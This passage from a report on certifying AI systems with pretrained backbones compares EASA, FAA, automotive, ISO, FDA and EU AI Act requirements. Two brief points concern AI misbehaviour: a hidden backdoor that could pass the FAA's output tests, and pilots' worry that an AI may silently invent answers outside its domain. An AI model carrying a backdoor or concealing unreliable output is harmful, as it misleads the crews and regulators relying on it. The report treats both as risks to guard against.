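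EASA's position on training tools partly helps teams that use a pretrained backbone. Applicants who want credit for the training process have to qualify the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries. The runway team could do that for its own fine-tuning, but not for a pretraining run that another organisation finished years earlier. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would rather have applicants rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. The backbone detector's developers can test their finished model as thoroughly as any other team. But they still have to meet the objectives on data and learning, one of which is to provide a quantified bound on how well the model generalises.

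### The American approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual applications and plans to write general rules later. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, and none of its seven principles specifically addresses pretrained or generative models. One principle separates "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" models, which keep adapting. The first approvals will go only to learned models. A frozen backbone detector would qualify as learned, but a notices assistant on a hosted model probably wouldn't if the supplier could change the model at any time.

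Until general rules exist, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for each project in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations.

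This is a useful precedent for small networks, but it has little bearing on foundation models. If the original algorithm is available as a reference, engineers can calculate the right altitude for any input, much as they could look up the right advice for the collision-avoidance networks. The runway detector has no such reference, and its backbone was trained on images the team didn't choose.

ARP6983/ED-324 is supposed to give the two regulators a common standard, as DO-178C does for conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026, but June 2026 slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, put it at the end of the year. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

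Both regulators have reservations about the draft. EASA is mainly worried that it will arrive too late to support its own rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers make a model and pays too little attention to the model they deploy. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

| Characteristic | What it means for the runway detector |
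|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the predicted corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What the detector does inside its ODD, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good its calculated corners are |
| Sensitivity | How far a corner moves when the image changes slightly |
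| Data completeness | Whether the photographs cover all valid inputs |

The FAA's list suits the backbone detector better than a process standard does. The detector's developers can measure the first five characteristics on the finished network without knowing how it was pretrained. Their own photographs could satisfy the sixth, unless the FAA also expects an account of the pretraining images. But a network with a hidden backdoor could do well on all six. Records of where the data and weights came from are one of the few defences against backdoors, so the process evidence that the FAA considers overemphasised is still useful.

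### Objections from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has two main objections to EASA's plans. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for aircraft. It also worries that an AI system may invent an answer outside its ODD without telling the crew.

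EASA partly addressed this in statements to Halldale. It classifies systems by their authority, initially limits their criticality, and does not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. It also wants operators to understand a system's limitations well enough to intervene safely. A formal reply will come only when EASA responds to the comments on its proposal.

These safeguards don't resolve the disagreement about authority, because Level 2 allows an AI system to carry out actions automatically while a person supervises, and the pilots reject that kind of limited authority. The dispute may not have practical consequences for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

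The black-box objection, taken literally, would also exclude the small-network detector, because nobody can fully trace how a few million parameters produce a corner position. EASA asks for explanations that suit their audience. A pilot needs to know when to distrust the detector, while an accident investigator needs much more technical detail. Where full insight isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures. This is reasonable for the runway detector, since a guard can check its output against other instruments, but less convincing for a free-text assistant, which has no comparable guard.

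Manufacturers worry more about having to satisfy two regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that separate American and European processes would duplicate work and could make machine learning too expensive to certify. They want both regulators to endorse the joint standard, recognise each other's findings and run joint pilot projects. The regulators have pledged to make full use of their existing safety agreement, but the pledge doesn't specify which evidence both will accept.

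### Cars and general functional safety

The car industry already has ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification that car makers can adopt voluntarily. It adapts two existing car standards to AI: ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. The specification addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, such as a missed pedestrian, as well as by design errors and random hardware faults.

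A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 derives safety requirements for the AI system, manages the quality and coverage of its data, and chooses protective measures in the architecture. The team then verifies the system, analyses how it could still fail, plans how to monitor it in service, and builds an assurance argument from the results. AMLAS has similar steps.

The specification covers machine learning without focusing on a particular type of network, so a detector with a pretrained backbone falls within its scope, but the car maker still lacks the missing evidence about pretraining. The scope excludes specific guidance on software tools that use AI, which seems to leave out an image generator that a team uses only to produce training data.

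ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but it offers a useful way to classify AI. One scale describes how engineers use the AI, from automatic decisions inside a safety function, through use only during development, to uses that can't affect safety. The other has three classes of technology:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
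- Class II: existing standards don't fully apply, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods to achieve them.
- Class III: engineers can't identify a sufficient set of properties and methods.

The small-network detector would probably be in Class II. The backbone detector could also be in Class II if assessors accepted tests of the finished network in place of a full account of pretraining. An assistant that writes free text looks closer to Class III, while one that fills in fixed records for software to check looks closer to Class II. The successor, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026. ELISA highlights the draft's appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could help teams that use generated data.

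### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA regulates medical devices mainly according to their intended use and risk, so using a foundation model doesn't by itself put a device in a special category. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device with new technology can qualify if the technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

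The two Aidoc tools whose FDA summaries mention a foundation model took this route. Testers can compare each finding the tools flag with the judgement of radiologists. The FDA therefore accepts foundation models in at least some devices with a narrow, checkable output. These clearances are weak support for a device that writes free-text advice, because such a device may have no comparable predecessor and its possible errors are much harder to list.

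The FDA has discussed generative AI publicly since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting to the subject. The agency's current discussion paper sets no policy, so manufacturers of devices that use generative AI still have to follow the ordinary procedures and agree with the FDA case by case on what evidence is needed.

### What the EU AI Act makes model providers disclose

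The AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk AI systems and another for providers of general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that EU negotiators moved them to December 2027 for areas such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the EU Council's final approval in June, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July.

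For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves the high-risk requirements to each sector's rules, so neither date is a direct deadline for the runway detector. Article 108 of the Act requires EU aviation rules to take those requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider has to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents include the tasks the model is intended for, its architecture, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider may protect trade secrets. For the notices assistant, this leaves several gaps:

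| What the team needs | What the provider has to supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test notices were in the training text | The type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated it | A way to search for individual notices |
| How often the model omits a closure | General information on capabilities and limitations | A failure rate for this task |
| Known faults that could affect summaries | The same general information | A list of specific faults for each version |
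| Warning before the model changes | Up-to-date documentation | A promise to keep the tested version available |

The second gap is unavoidable, since the provider doesn't know the assistant's requirement or its prompt. The provider could fill the other three, but Article 53 doesn't require it to.

The Act gives even less help to teams that take the safer course of running a frozen copy themselves. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training content. That summary could show which large collections the model was trained on, but not whether the training data included a particular notice.

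The runway detector's backbone may not count as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's indicative test, from its July 2025 guidelines, is that training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. DINO backbones generate none of these, so by this test their provider wouldn't have to give the runway team documentation, however many images they were trained on. The test is more likely to cover the image generator used for the generated-data detector, but the documentation wouldn't show whether the generator places runway corners correctly.

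Teams can ask for more in a contract. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. In the version adopted in 2024, this requirement applies directly to high-risk medical devices but not to aircraft, so the runway team would have to negotiate for searchable pretraining data, fault reports and frozen versions without that legal support.
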